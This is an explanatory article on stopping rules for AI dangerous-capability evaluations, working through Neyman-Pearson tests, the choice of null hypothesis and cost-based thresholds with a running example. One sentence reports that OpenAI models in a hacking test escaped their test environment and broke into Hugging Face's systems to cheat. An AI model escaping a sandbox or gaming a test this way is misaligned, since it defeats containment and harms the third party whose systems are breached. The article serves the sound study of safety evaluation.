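# Stopping rules for dangerous-capability evaluations when a miss costs more than a false alarm: Neyman-Pearson tests and Wald's sequential test

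## What a dangerous-capability evaluation decides, and the two ways it can be wrong

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a set of trials to find out whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm. The companies that build the most capable models run these evaluations, as do independent organisations to which they give access and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, the tests mostly concern whether a model can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automate sophisticated cyberattacks, or carry out AI research on its own.

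In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Carter Musheno calls a capability dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. A model that can explain uranium enrichment adds little for a person who has no centrifuges, but one that can break into networks can do much of a cyberattack alone, because the whole attack happens online.

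### Trials, thresholds and elicitation

Each trial in an evaluation is one attempt by the model at one task, scored as a success or a failure. The task may be a question about virology, or a simulated company network that the model has to take over. A model can succeed at a task once and fail the next time, so testers repeat each task. AISI's *Optimal stopping* defines the size of an evaluation as the number of tasks multiplied by the number of repetitions.

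A threshold is the level of capability at which a developer has committed to act. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes one of Anthropic's thresholds, which is reached when AI makes capabilities advance at twice their fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research. No single test can show whether this has happened, so someone has to decide which score on which tasks would count as reaching the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum ranks this decision among the hardest parts of the work.

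Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and computing budget that testers use to draw out what a model can do. Developers often keep a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because they reason that a determined attacker would get around refusals.

If testers conclude that a model lacks the capability, the developer can release it as planned. If they conclude that the model has it, the developer may add safeguards, delay the release, halt further training or limit who gets access. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills. The more capable of the model's two versions went to participants in Project Glasswing, a programme for selected organisations, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*.

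### Who pays for each error

The verdict can be wrong in two ways. A miss occurs when testers declare a capability absent but the model has it. A false alarm occurs when they declare it present but the model lacks it. Here, m is the probability of a miss that testers will tolerate, and f is the probability of a false alarm that they will tolerate.

A miss mostly hurts people who had no part in the decision, such as patients in a hospital whose network goes down or people exposed to a pathogen. The harm can also be hard to undo. A developer that can quickly change or withdraw a deployed model has some protection against harms that build up gradually, but the Frontier Model Forum points out that this does little against a severe harm that comes without warning.

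After a false alarm, the developer loses sales and spends engineering time on safeguards the model did not need. Users wait longer for the model or have harmless requests refused. CSIS argues that restricting models also harms network defenders, who use the same skills as attackers. After an intrusion in July 2026, for example, the AI company Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours rather than days. This argument applies only partly to false alarms, because it concerns models that really are good at hacking, and a model flagged by mistake is probably weaker at defense too.

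The developer deciding whether to release a model bears much of the loss from a false alarm but, apart from lawsuits and damage to its reputation, relatively little of the loss from a miss. A stopping point that minimises the developer's losses will therefore generally differ from one that minimises everyone's combined losses.

The Frontier Model Forum says that developers may choose to send too many models on for further assessment, because overlooking a harmful capability has graver consequences than some additional testing. This is easy to accept at the screening stage, where a false alarm adds a few days of work. At the last stage a false alarm delays a product, so the claim that a miss is worse needs a separate defence. Few people would dispute that claim for a biological weapon, but it is much less clear how many times worse a miss is, and any calculation requires that number.

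### Successes and failures as evidence

In April 2026 AISI gave Mythos Preview two simulated networks to attack. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model took over a 32-step corporate network called The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Those three successes were enough to show that it could take over small, weakly defended networks, despite the seven failures. The model never finished the other network, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems. AISI did not conclude from this that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network.

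AISI then tested a newer checkpoint, a later snapshot of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that this checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. Anthropic may have trained the ability into the model in the meantime, so the later result does not prove that the earlier checkpoint had it. But anyone who concluded from the April failure that "Mythos Preview" could not complete Cooling Tower would have been wrong within weeks.

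A model can do something if it does it under some conditions, so one success is enough to show the capability, while a failure shows only that the model did not succeed with that attempt's prompt, tools and budget. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes from philosophy the idea that a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", so a system can have the competence and still perform poorly. Sometimes a model fails just because the attempt was too short. No model that AISI tested could finish The Last Ones on a budget below 30 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*.

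Successes need checking too, because a model can score well by stealing the answers. In the July intrusion, OpenAI models taking a hacking test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems for information that helped them cheat, though in that case the cheating was itself a fair demonstration of the skill. Testers therefore want a success that they can reproduce and whose record they have read. Even then, the result applies only to the conditions tested. AISI's two networks had no active defenders, and the institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would get into a well-defended system.

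OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. That result is clear without statistics. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), and that result is hard to interpret. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) held that existing tests could not yet rule out a given harmful capability. The Frontier Model Forum likewise advises caution with negative results, which may reflect a flaw in the experiment or too few trials. Statistics can help directly with the number of trials.

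### A running example

In this example, a model is dangerous if it succeeds in 10% of trials at some task, and safe if it succeeds in 2%. If m is 0.1% and f is 10%, the test is allowed to clear one in a thousand dangerous models and flag one in ten safe ones. These numbers are illustrative, and a real tester would have to justify each one.

A safe model still succeeds now and then, so "absent" is used loosely here. One success proves that the rate is above zero, but not that it is 10%.

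Whether a 2% success rate counts as "safe" depends on the harm. An attacker who can try a hundred times unnoticed has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once with the "safe" model. The example therefore suits harms where each failed attempt uses up scarce material, risks discovery, or otherwise sets the attacker back. Rates between 2% and 10% fall in neither class, and a tester who picks these numbers accepts either verdict for a model in that range.

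In this setting, a success is still much stronger evidence than a failure. A dangerous model is five times as likely as a safe one to succeed in any given trial (10% against 2%), while a safe model is only 1.09 times as likely as a dangerous one to fail (98% against 90%). Since 1.09 multiplied by itself about 19 times makes 5, it takes about 19 failures to cancel one success. Twelve failures in a row give little reassurance, because a dangerous model would produce them with probability 0.9¹², or 28%, which is more than 280 times the miss probability that the example tolerates.

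This arithmetic assumes that no trial affects another and that every trial has the same success probability, but real trials often break both assumptions.

### Why the stopping point matters

More trials would reduce both errors, but they take money and time. AISI says some evaluations of the strongest models now need hundreds of millions of tokens. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that AISI's hacking trials, at a limit of 50 million tokens, cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, while Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, mentions benchmarks where a single task uses hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens. Most of the cost comes from repetition. At $10 an attempt, forty attempts at each of a hundred tasks would cost $40,000.

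For a company or a government that is not much money, and time may well be the tighter limit. Some testers told the news site Axios in July 2026 that they now get days with a model before its release, down from weeks. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, researchers also often share one access point with other testers and reach its usage cap before they can run a large evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that a proper assessment of a model near a threshold takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, so testers can have less time than the assessment needs.

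The timing makes this worse. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes how, until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. A bad result at that point is about as inconvenient as it can be. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also found, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that models are becoming harder to test on the skills that matter in AI research.

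Under such pressure, the choice of when to stop can change the verdict. Suppose a tester plans 40 trials and will declare the capability absent if at most 2 succeed. A model with a true success rate of 10% passes this test 22% of the time. If the tester also checks after 20 trials and stops there when at most 1 has succeeded, the standard still seems to be a success rate of 5% or less. But the dangerous model's chance of passing rises to 43%, because it now has two chances to pass.

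Stopping at the first success biases the result the other way, toward false alarms. The safe model in the running example has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred trials, so a tester who runs trials until one succeeds will flag nearly every model.

This can happen without bad faith. Companies grant access voluntarily, and testers have to keep good relations with them, as Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, told Axios. A tester who is short of time and has a reassuring interim result has a strong incentive to stop. Some developers write down their methods and planned analysis beforehand, partly to prevent people from searching for the result they want. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that a rigid plan would lock in the faults of a new test, which often appear only once the test is running.

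Testers would like a rule, fixed in advance, that lets them stop early without the bias. AISI has built one such tool, optstop, which ends sampling once the estimate of the success rate is precise enough or has stopped becoming more precise. Pilditch, who developed it, recognised that sampling could end before a rare success appears. When the estimated rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the remaining uncertainty by five by default, so that sampling continues for longer. Apart from that adjustment, the stopping rule does not account for how harmful a miss would be.

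Statisticians have older methods that start from the two kinds of error. In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson showed how to make one kind as rare as possible while keeping the other below a chosen limit. In the 1940s Abraham Wald devised the sequential probability ratio test, in which the tester weighs the evidence after every trial and stops as soon as there is enough to decide. Can a tester use these methods to derive a stopping rule from the costs of a miss and a false alarm, and what must be true of the trials for that rule to keep the error rates within their chosen limits?

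## Neyman-Pearson testing: choosing which error to cap

Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, looked for "rules to govern our behaviour" under which a person who keeps following them will seldom be wrong, rather than trying to find out whether any one hypothesis is true. For a dangerous-capability evaluation, such a rule lists in advance the results on which the tester will declare the capability absent. Every other result counts as "present". Neyman (1977), in *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics*, credits Émile Borel with the requirement that the tester choose the criterion before looking at the results.

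A test compares two hypotheses, and the tester keeps one of them, the null hypothesis, unless the data provide enough evidence to reject it. Rejecting a true null is a type I error, and keeping a false null is a type II error. The tester can take either "safe" or "dangerous" as the null, and the choice matters a great deal when trials are scarce. Suppose for now that the null is "dangerous", so that a type I error is a miss and a type II error is a false alarm.

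### The lemma and its proof

A tester can avoid all misses by never clearing a model, but it is harder to keep misses below a cap while clearing as many safe models as possible. Neyman and Pearson solved this problem with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result if the model is dangerous divided by its probability if the model is safe. The tester lists the results that will clear a model, starting with the lowest ratio and stopping before misses would exceed the cap. Their lemma is that no other test with as few misses has fewer false alarms.

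To prove this, let D(x) be the probability that a dangerous model produces the result x, and S(x) the probability that a safe model does. Let A be the set of results on which the likelihood-ratio test clears the model, which are those with D(x) ≤ k·S(x) for some constant k. Let B be the set on which a rival test clears it, and suppose the rival has no more misses than the likelihood-ratio test. Results in both sets count equally for both tests, so only the results on which the tests disagree matter. Let D(A only) be the total probability that a dangerous model produces a result in A but not in B, and define D(B only), S(A only) and S(B only) likewise.

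1. The rival has no more misses, so D(B only) ≤ D(A only).
2. Every result in A has S(x) ≥ D(x)/k, so S(A only) ≥ D(A only)/k.
3. Every result outside A has S(x) < D(x)/k, so S(B only) ≤ D(B only)/k.

Together, these inequalities give S(A only) ≥ D(A only)/k ≥ D(B only)/k ≥ S(B only). A safe model is therefore at least as likely to fall in A as in B, so the likelihood-ratio test is no more likely to raise a false alarm than the other test.

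Each result x that the tester clears adds D(x) to the miss rate and S(x) to the rate at which safe models are correctly released. The likelihood-ratio test clears the results with the highest ratio of S(x) to D(x) first, until the miss rate reaches the cap.

With a fixed number of trials, swapping one failure for a success in the running example multiplies the likelihood ratio by about 5.4, so ranking results by likelihood ratio is the same as ranking them by the number of successes. The best test therefore clears the model if it succeeds at most c times, for some number c. Any other pair of rates would give the same ranking, so this rule is also the best one when the safe rate is 1% rather than 2%. A model with a success rate above 10% is even less likely to be cleared than one at exactly 10%.

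### What the cap does and does not promise

Neyman and Pearson compared the tester's problem to Laplace's question of how many judges' votes a court should require for a conviction. Whether it is worse to convict an innocent person or to acquit a guilty one depends on the punishment and on how dangerous released criminals are. They wrote that mathematics can only show how to control and minimise the two risks, and they left the balance between them to the investigator.

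The Neyman-Pearson lemma takes m, the cap on the probability of a miss, as given. If a tester sets m at 20%, the lemma gives the best test for that cap, even if 20% is recklessly high. The theory also uses only the ranking of the two errors. For a given m, the lemma gives the same test whether a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm or a million times as bad. It contains no method for deriving m from the loss ratio (the loss from a miss divided by the loss from a false alarm).

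The cap also describes the rule rather than any particular model. Neyman pointed out in 1977 that the long run over which such a cap holds can include different tests, not just one test repeated. An institute that tests many capabilities in different ways, always with a 0.1% cap on misses, will wrongly clear at most about one in a thousand of the dangerous models it tests. But a model it has cleared is not necessarily 99.9% likely to be safe, since that also depends on how common dangerous models are. *Harmonizing Methods of Scientific Inference With the Precautionary Principle* (Adelman, 2004) describes a US appeals court that made this kind of mistake when it took a 95% confidence level to mean that a scientific fact was at least 95% certain.

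### Which hypothesis should stand by default?

Swapping the null swaps the names of the errors, and it also changes what happens when the evidence is thin.

| | Null is "safe" | Null is "dangerous" |
|---|---|---|
| Type I error | False alarm | Miss |
| Type II error | Miss | False alarm |
| Who has to bring evidence | Whoever says the capability is present | Whoever says it is absent |
| Verdict if nobody runs a trial | Absent | Present |

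Suppose a tester has time for only 12 trials. If the null hypothesis is that the model is safe, and false alarms are capped at 10%, the tester needs at least two successes to reject the null, because a safe model succeeds at least once in 12 trials 22% of the time. A dangerous model succeeds fewer than two times in 66% of such tests, and the tester then clears it and can truthfully report finding no significant evidence of the capability.

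Suppose the null hypothesis is that the model is dangerous, and the miss rate is capped at 0.1%. The same 12 trials are then too few to clear any model, even one that fails the task every time, so every safe model stays flagged until evaluators run more.

The study is too small in both cases, and the null determines who suffers for it. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) describes the same pattern for radioactive contamination. In EPA's guidance, too little statistical power means that clean items fail if the null is "contaminated", and that contaminated items pass if the null is "clean". (Power is the probability of rejecting the null when it is false.)

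Neyman advised deciding which error is more important to avoid and choosing the null so that this error is the type I error. His example was a test of whether a food additive causes cancer. The manufacturer may care most about not having a harmless product condemned, and would take "not carcinogenic" as the null. A consumer would take "carcinogenic" as the null, and would want a very small probability of rejecting it wrongly. Neyman called the judgement subjective and did not say whose should prevail. In AI, the developer's position is roughly that of the manufacturer, and the public's is roughly that of the consumer. If a miss is the worse error, following his advice means taking "dangerous" as the null.

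Contrary to Neyman's advice, people often choose the null so that the more serious error is type II. In a classroom exercise from East Carolina University, the null is that a new drug does not raise the cancer rate. When the instructor asks which error is more serious, most students choose the type II error, declaring an unsafe drug safe. Under Neyman's advice, the null would be that the drug does raise the cancer rate.

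Another way to protect against misses is to keep "safe" as the null but trust a negative result only if the test had high power. Mayo (2015), in *Neyman*, quotes a 1955 paper in which Neyman warns against treating a failure to reject the null as confirmation of it. The test in question had little chance of detecting a departure from the null, and Neyman wrote that the situation would have been "radically different" with power above 0.95. A tester who tolerates a miss rate of 0.1% would need power of 99.9%.

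If the tester fixes both m and f and runs enough trials to meet both, the choice of null doesn't matter, because the same cutoff on the number of successes serves either way. But evaluations often don't do this. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, require the tester to establish absence by showing that the success rate is below a safety threshold. They applied their tests to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports of absence had too little power at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

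The meaning of "false positive" depends on which hypothesis is the null. EPA's *The Planning Phase of the Data Life Cycle* (2000), part of a manual for surveying radioactive sites, takes "exceeds the release criterion" as its null. It therefore calls releasing a contaminated site a "false positive", while most people testing an AI model would call the equivalent mistake a false negative.

### The running example with a fixed number of trials

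In the running example, a dangerous model succeeds in 10% of trials and a safe one in 2%; m is 0.1% and f is 10%. The probability of exactly k successes in n independent trials with success rate p is C(n, k)·pᵏ·(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k trials succeed. Summing this probability from k = 0 to k = c gives the probability that the tester clears the model.

The strictest rule allows no successes. A dangerous model fails 66 times in a row with probability 0.9⁶⁶, or 0.096%, just under the cap. With 65 trials the figure is 0.106%, so 66 is the smallest number of trials that can clear a model. AISI's ten attempts at each of its simulated networks would be far too few. But a safe model gets through 66 trials without a success only 26% of the time, so the tester flags about 74% of safe models.

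Allowing a few successes fixes this but requires more trials. Each row below gives the smallest number of trials that keeps the miss rate below 0.1%.

| Successes allowed | Trials | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66 | 0.096% | 74% |
| 1 | 89 | 0.092% | 53% |
| 2 | 108 | 0.096% | 37% |
| 3 | 126 | 0.096% | 25% |
| 4 | 143 | 0.096% | 16% |
| 5 | 159 | 0.098% | 10.1% |
| 6 | 175 | 0.096% | 6.3% |

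The design with 159 trials slightly exceeds the 10% limit on false alarms. The smallest fixed design that meets both limits has 175 trials and clears a model that succeeds at most 6 times. A tester who is allowed to stop early can use fewer trials on average.

The miss rate is slightly below the cap because the number of successes must be a whole number. A tester could raise it to the cap by randomly clearing about 2% of the models with exactly 7 successes in 175 trials. This would lower the false-alarm rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and releasing a model by lottery would be hard to explain to the public. Mayo remarks that almost everyone rejects such randomised tests.

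The 66-trial design can also require the tester to flag a model when the evidence favours its being safe. Suppose the model succeeds once. A safe model is about 51 times as likely as a dangerous one to produce this result, but the tester still has to flag it because clearing it would break the cap on misses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes the related point that a single harmful output in a long enough run of trials can favour the safer hypothesis, because the more dangerous hypothesis predicted more of them.

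If the tester had taken "safe" as the null for the same 66 trials and capped false alarms at 10%, they would have cleared the model on up to 3 successes. The false-alarm probability would then be 4.3% and the miss probability 9.3%, more than 90 times the tolerated level. With only 66 trials, no cutoff keeps both errors within their limits. In a summary quoted by QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, Abraham Wald wrote that a tester with a fixed number of observations can make either error as small as desired, but not both.

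Neyman complained that experimenters often ignored power, and thought a test with 2% power was not worth running. The 66-trial design has 26% power. Neyman's four remedies were to redesign the experiment, find a more powerful test, relax the cap or collect more observations. By the lemma, no test of the same counts is more powerful, and relaxing the cap defeats the purpose, so the remaining options are to run more trials or design a better experiment.

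The 66-trial design raises too many false alarms when safe models succeed 2% of the time. If they succeeded in no more than about 0.16% of trials, the same design would meet both error limits. Evaluators could therefore choose a task that a weak model almost never completes by luck, such as a long attack on a simulated network, which would need far fewer trials than a task the model can sometimes guess its way through.

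### Models between 2% and 10%

Neither cap covers the models in this gap, and the designs with 66 and 175 trials treat them very differently.

| True success rate | Cleared with 66 trials | Cleared with 175 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 26% | 94% |
| 4% | 6.8% | 45% |
| 5% | 3.4% | 22% |
| 6% | 1.7% | 9.5% |
| 8% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The larger study is more likely to clear a model anywhere in the gap. Its extra trials are used to clear safe models more often, but they also raise the chance of clearing models at 4% or 5%. Going from 66 trials to 175 raises that chance for a 5% model from about 3% to 22%. Anyone who considers a 5% model dangerous would count this as an increase in misses, even though both designs keep to the advertised 0.1% cap.

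EPA calls the corresponding range for radioactive sites the gray region, where a wrong decision has relatively minor consequences. Under either null hypothesis, the top of the region marks the point where the harm becomes serious. If the null is "exceeds the release criterion", the top is the legal limit. Every site in the region then meets the limit, so the only possible mistake is to hold back a site that could have been released. If the null is "clean", PNNL's *When the Null Hypothesis = Site is clean* places the top where wrongly declaring a site clean begins to have significant consequences.

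For AI, someone has to justify the 10% dangerous rate in terms of harm. If a 5% success rate would already be unacceptable, then the dangerous rate is 5%, and telling 5% from 2% with the same m and f takes more than 700 trials. If a tester can't run that many, lowering the safe rate would be more honest than leaving the dangerous rate at 10%, which hides the problem. The test then limits false alarms only for models well below 2%, so some fairly harmless models stay flagged, but the cap on misses still covers every model at or above 5%.

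Nobody has measured where serious harm begins. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that capability thresholds can be fairly abstract. For example, testers cannot watch an amateur build a bioweapon with AI, but they can check whether a model helps an amateur pass a multiple-choice test on how to synthesise a pathogen. No known formula converts a success rate on that test into the risk that an amateur builds a bioweapon, which is a reason to set the dangerous rate low. *Safety Cases* (2024) similarly asks developers who argue that a model cannot cause a catastrophe to show a large margin of safety, because later additions to the model may make it more capable.

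### Does a null of "dangerous" presume guilt?

Developers can object that this null presumes every new model is dangerous and leaves them to prove a negative. A regulator who dislikes a model could also demand a miss probability so low that no developer could afford enough trials to meet it. In environmental science the usual presumption is the opposite, which Adelman describes as benign until proven guilty. A pesticide, for example, counts as harmless until a study shows otherwise.

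Part of the objection comes from reading the null hypothesis as something the tester believes. A tester can think a model is probably safe and still want evidence before releasing it. Neyman (1957), in *"Inductive Behavior" as a Basic Concept of Philosophy of Science*, described acting on a test result as a "calculated risk", an act of will rather than a deduction. If one model in a hundred is dangerous, about 86% of the models that the 175-trial design flags are safe. A flag means only that the trials did not rule out the capability, so presenting it as proof of danger is a misuse.

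Taking "safe" as the null also puts a burden of proof on whoever would have to demonstrate the danger, and they may have only a few days of access to the model, or none. A Macmillan statistics textbook makes the same observation about buyers who inspect a sample from a truckload: a type I error hurts the producer, and a type II error hurts the consumer. The environmental economist Talbot Page, whom Adelman quotes, argued in 1978 that the harm from wrongly trusting a toxic chemical can far exceed the modest benefits lost by wrongly restricting a harmless one.

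The comparison with a criminal trial supports Neyman's advice. Courts presume innocence because they regard convicting an innocent person as the worse error. Someone who accepts that missing a bioweapon capability is worse than delaying a product should therefore presume that the model has the capability.

Making "dangerous" the null also has a practical advantage, because it puts the burden of proof on the developer, who controls the model and the computing power needed to test it. A developer who wants to release a model then has good reason to pay for more trials. AISI's hacking trials cost about $10 each on average, so the 109 extra trials that bring false alarms down from 74% to 6% would cost about $1,100. If "safe" is the null, the same developer does better with a small study. Some developers have accepted the burden in principle. In *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*,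 Duvenaud (2024) said his team's work at Anthropic aimed to make the case that a model is not going to be dangerous, and called this "a really hard claim to support".

The objection is stronger for models that nobody has reason to suspect. *Safety Cases* acknowledges that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Running 175 trials to confirm this would be a waste. Radiation regulators allow either presumption. The EPA manual offers "indistinguishable from background" as an alternative null for surveys whose main question is whether a site has any excess radioactivity, and EPA's Science Advisory Board has supported including a null of "meets the release criteria" in a revised edition. An AI regulator could also allow either presumption, and use the null of "dangerous" only for models that a quick screening test has not already placed far below the threshold.

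## From the costs of errors to a decision threshold

The Neyman-Pearson lemma gives the best test for a chosen cap on misses, but someone has to choose the cap. A tester who can say, before any trials, how likely the model is to be dangerous and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm can instead calculate how much evidence it takes to clear the model.

### The expected-cost rule

The loss ratio, L, is the loss from a miss divided by the loss from a false alarm. Suppose that after the trials the tester puts the probability that the model is dangerous at P. If the loss from a false alarm is 1, the expected loss is P × L for clearing the model and 1 − P for flagging it. The expected loss from clearing is no greater than that from flagging when P/(1 − P) ≤ 1/L. The left-hand side is the odds of danger after the trials, called the posterior odds. With L = 100, the tester should clear the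 model only if P is at most 1/101, or just under 1%.

By Bayes' theorem, the posterior odds equal the prior odds (the odds before the trials) multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The tester should therefore clear the model only if

likelihood ratio ≤ 1/(L × prior odds).

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Bandana Kaur states this rule for AI red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to draw out harmful behaviour. The principle is much older. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) calls it the Bayes criterion and points out that a choice between two actions depends only on ratios of differences between outcomes.

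The "cost of a miss" is the extra cost of clearing a dangerous model rather than flagging it. If the developer would release a flagged model anyway, with safeguards that prevent half the harm, a miss costs only that half. The cost is also an average, since most dangerous models would probably not cause a disaster. As an invented example, if clearing a dangerous model adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster, a miss costs $10 billion. If a false alarm costs $100 million, L, the ratio of the two costs, is 100.

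### How many failures are enough

In the running example, each failure multiplies the odds of danger by 0.918 (90% divided by 98%), and each success multiplies them by 5. The table shows how many failures, with no successes, it takes to clear a model.

| Loss ratio L | Even prior odds | 1 in 10 models dangerous | 1 in 100 models dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55 | 29 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 82 | 56 | 28 |
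| 100,000 | 136 | 110 | 82 |

The number of failures needed is the natural logarithm of L × prior odds, divided by 0.085 and rounded up. Making a miss ten times as bad therefore adds only about 27 failures. Someone who thinks a miss is 100,000 times as bad as a false alarm needs about two and a half times as many failures as someone who thinks it is 100 times as bad. At $10 a trial, the extra trials cost about $810.

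This helps testers only if their statistical model of the trials is right. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a dangerous model would score like a safe one, perhaps because the testers prompted it badly. The likelihood ratio then can't fall below 0.01, however many trials the model fails. A tester who starts from even prior odds and has L above 100 could never clear the model.

The prior matters as much as L because the rule uses only their product. If L = 100 and one model in a hundred is dangerous, a single failure is enough, so a tester who assumes these values has practically decided before the first trial. The table leaves out the cost of each further trial, which matters for deciding whether to continue.

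### The price implied by a cutoff

A published cutoff implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. A reader can recover that judgment by calculating the likelihood ratio for the worst result that still clears the model and for the mildest result that doesn't. In the design that allows 6 successes in 175 trials, the ratio is 1/114 at 6 successes and 1/21 at 7. The cutoff therefore suits someone for whom L × prior odds lies between about 21 and 114. Dividing these bounds by the prior odds gives the range for L.

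| Design | L × prior odds | L if 1 in 100 models is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 success in 12 trials | 0.09 to 0.51 | 9 to 51 |
| At most 2 in 40 | 0.19 to 1.0 | 18 to 101 |
| At most 3 in 66 | 0.31 to 1.7 | 31 to 169 |
| None in 66 | 51 to 276 | 5,000 to 27,000 |
| At most 6 in 175 | 21 to 114 | 2,100 to 11,000 |

A tester who takes "safe" as the null hypothesis and caps false alarms at 10% gets the 12-trial design. If the model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous before testing, using this design means treating a miss as at most about half as bad as a false alarm. Few people would defend that weighting for a biological weapon. The test is defensible only if the tester has good reason to think that dangerous models are rare.

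Many publications don't state which success rates count as dangerous and which as safe, so the reader has to choose them. The implied weight of a miss relative to a false alarm depends on that choice, so a critic should try several pairs of rates before accusing anyone of undervaluing a miss.

The last two designs have the same 0.1% cap on misses but imply different weights on a miss relative to a false alarm, and the gap grows much larger in large studies. With 1,000 trials, a tester who uses the full 0.1% will clear a model that succeeds 70 times. That result is over 300 trillion times as likely from a model with a 10% success rate as from one with a 2% rate. The tester keeps to the cap but uses all the extra data to avoid false alarms. With L × prior odds at 100, the expected-cost rule allows at most 47 successes in 1,000 trials, which makes both errors very rare. A tester with plenty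 of data should lower m rather than leave it at a customary value.

### Is this a judgement for testers to make?

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists, and so testers, can't avoid judging how bad an error would be. No evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be "will depend on how serious a mistake would be". People should want more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves that. Philosophers call the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one "inductive risk".

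Scientists might try to avoid this problem by reporting a probability and letting others decide what to do with it. Rudner replied that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value, which raises the same problem. Jeffrey denied that a scientist has to accept that hypothesis either, though he considered Rudner's reply one of the most serious difficulties for his own view.

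Jeffrey's main argument was that a scientist's decision to accept or reject a hypothesis cannot suit everyone who relies on it. A physician deciding whether to give children a polio vaccine and a veterinarian deciding whether to give it to monkeys may have the same evidence that the batch is free of live virus, but the physician should demand a higher probability that it is.

This is a good argument for publishing the likelihood ratio along with the verdict. After 55 straight failures the ratio is 0.0092, and it doesn't depend on L or a prior. A company offering the model to twenty vetted customers can multiply the ratio by its own prior odds and compare the result with its own 1/L. A government worried about the release of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) can do the same with its own values.

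But the tester still has to decide when to stop. Twenty straight failures are too few for any reader whose L × prior odds is above about 5.5, so a tester who stops there is choosing to disregard those readers. It would be better to collect enough evidence for the most demanding reader who is likely to rely on the result. Jeffrey rejected basing a single verdict on the strictest user's costs, because that verdict would be wrong for everyone with less at stake. His objection is much weaker when those costs determine only how much evidence to collect, since the other readers lose only the time and money spent on extra trials.

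### When nobody knows the costs or the odds

Nobody has measured L or the fraction of new models that have a given dangerous capability. This is a weakness, but a tester who uses a conventional cutoff also makes assumptions about both quantities, without stating them. Rudner warned against making such value decisions "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly". *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends that evaluators publish the loss ratio and prior odds behind their threshold, so that others can dispute them.

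People can also agree on a decision without agreeing on L. If the experts' values for L × prior odds run from 10 to 10,000, all of them would flag a model that had failed fewer than 28 times in a row, and all would clear it after 109 failures in a row. Their disagreement matters only between those points, and more trials will often settle it. A safe model will probably succeed once or twice during the trials, and each success takes about 19 more failures to offset.

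Abraham Wald proposed the minimax rule for cases where the prior is unknown. The tester calculates the expected loss if the model is dangerous and if it is safe, then chooses the cutoff that minimizes the larger of the two. With 175 trials and L = 100, the larger loss is 14% of the cost of a false alarm if the tester allows 5 successes, 9.6% with 6 and 28% with 7. The minimax cutoff is therefore 6, the same as in the original design. The two match because a tester who tolerates 10% false alarms and 0.1% misses is setting f/m to 100, which equals L.

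Jeffrey thought minimax was too pessimistic to be a general policy. Wald had shown that a minimax rule is usually the best rule for someone who holds the least favourable prior. If the tester may randomise on borderline results, that prior in the 175-trial design gives a 53% probability that the model is dangerous when L is 100, but 25% when L is 10,000. It is strange for this probability to depend on how much the tester minds a miss, since the model is the same in both cases. Jeffrey accepted that extreme caution is sometimes right but said that nobody had explained when. Minimax also removes the need to choose a prior but still requires a value for L.

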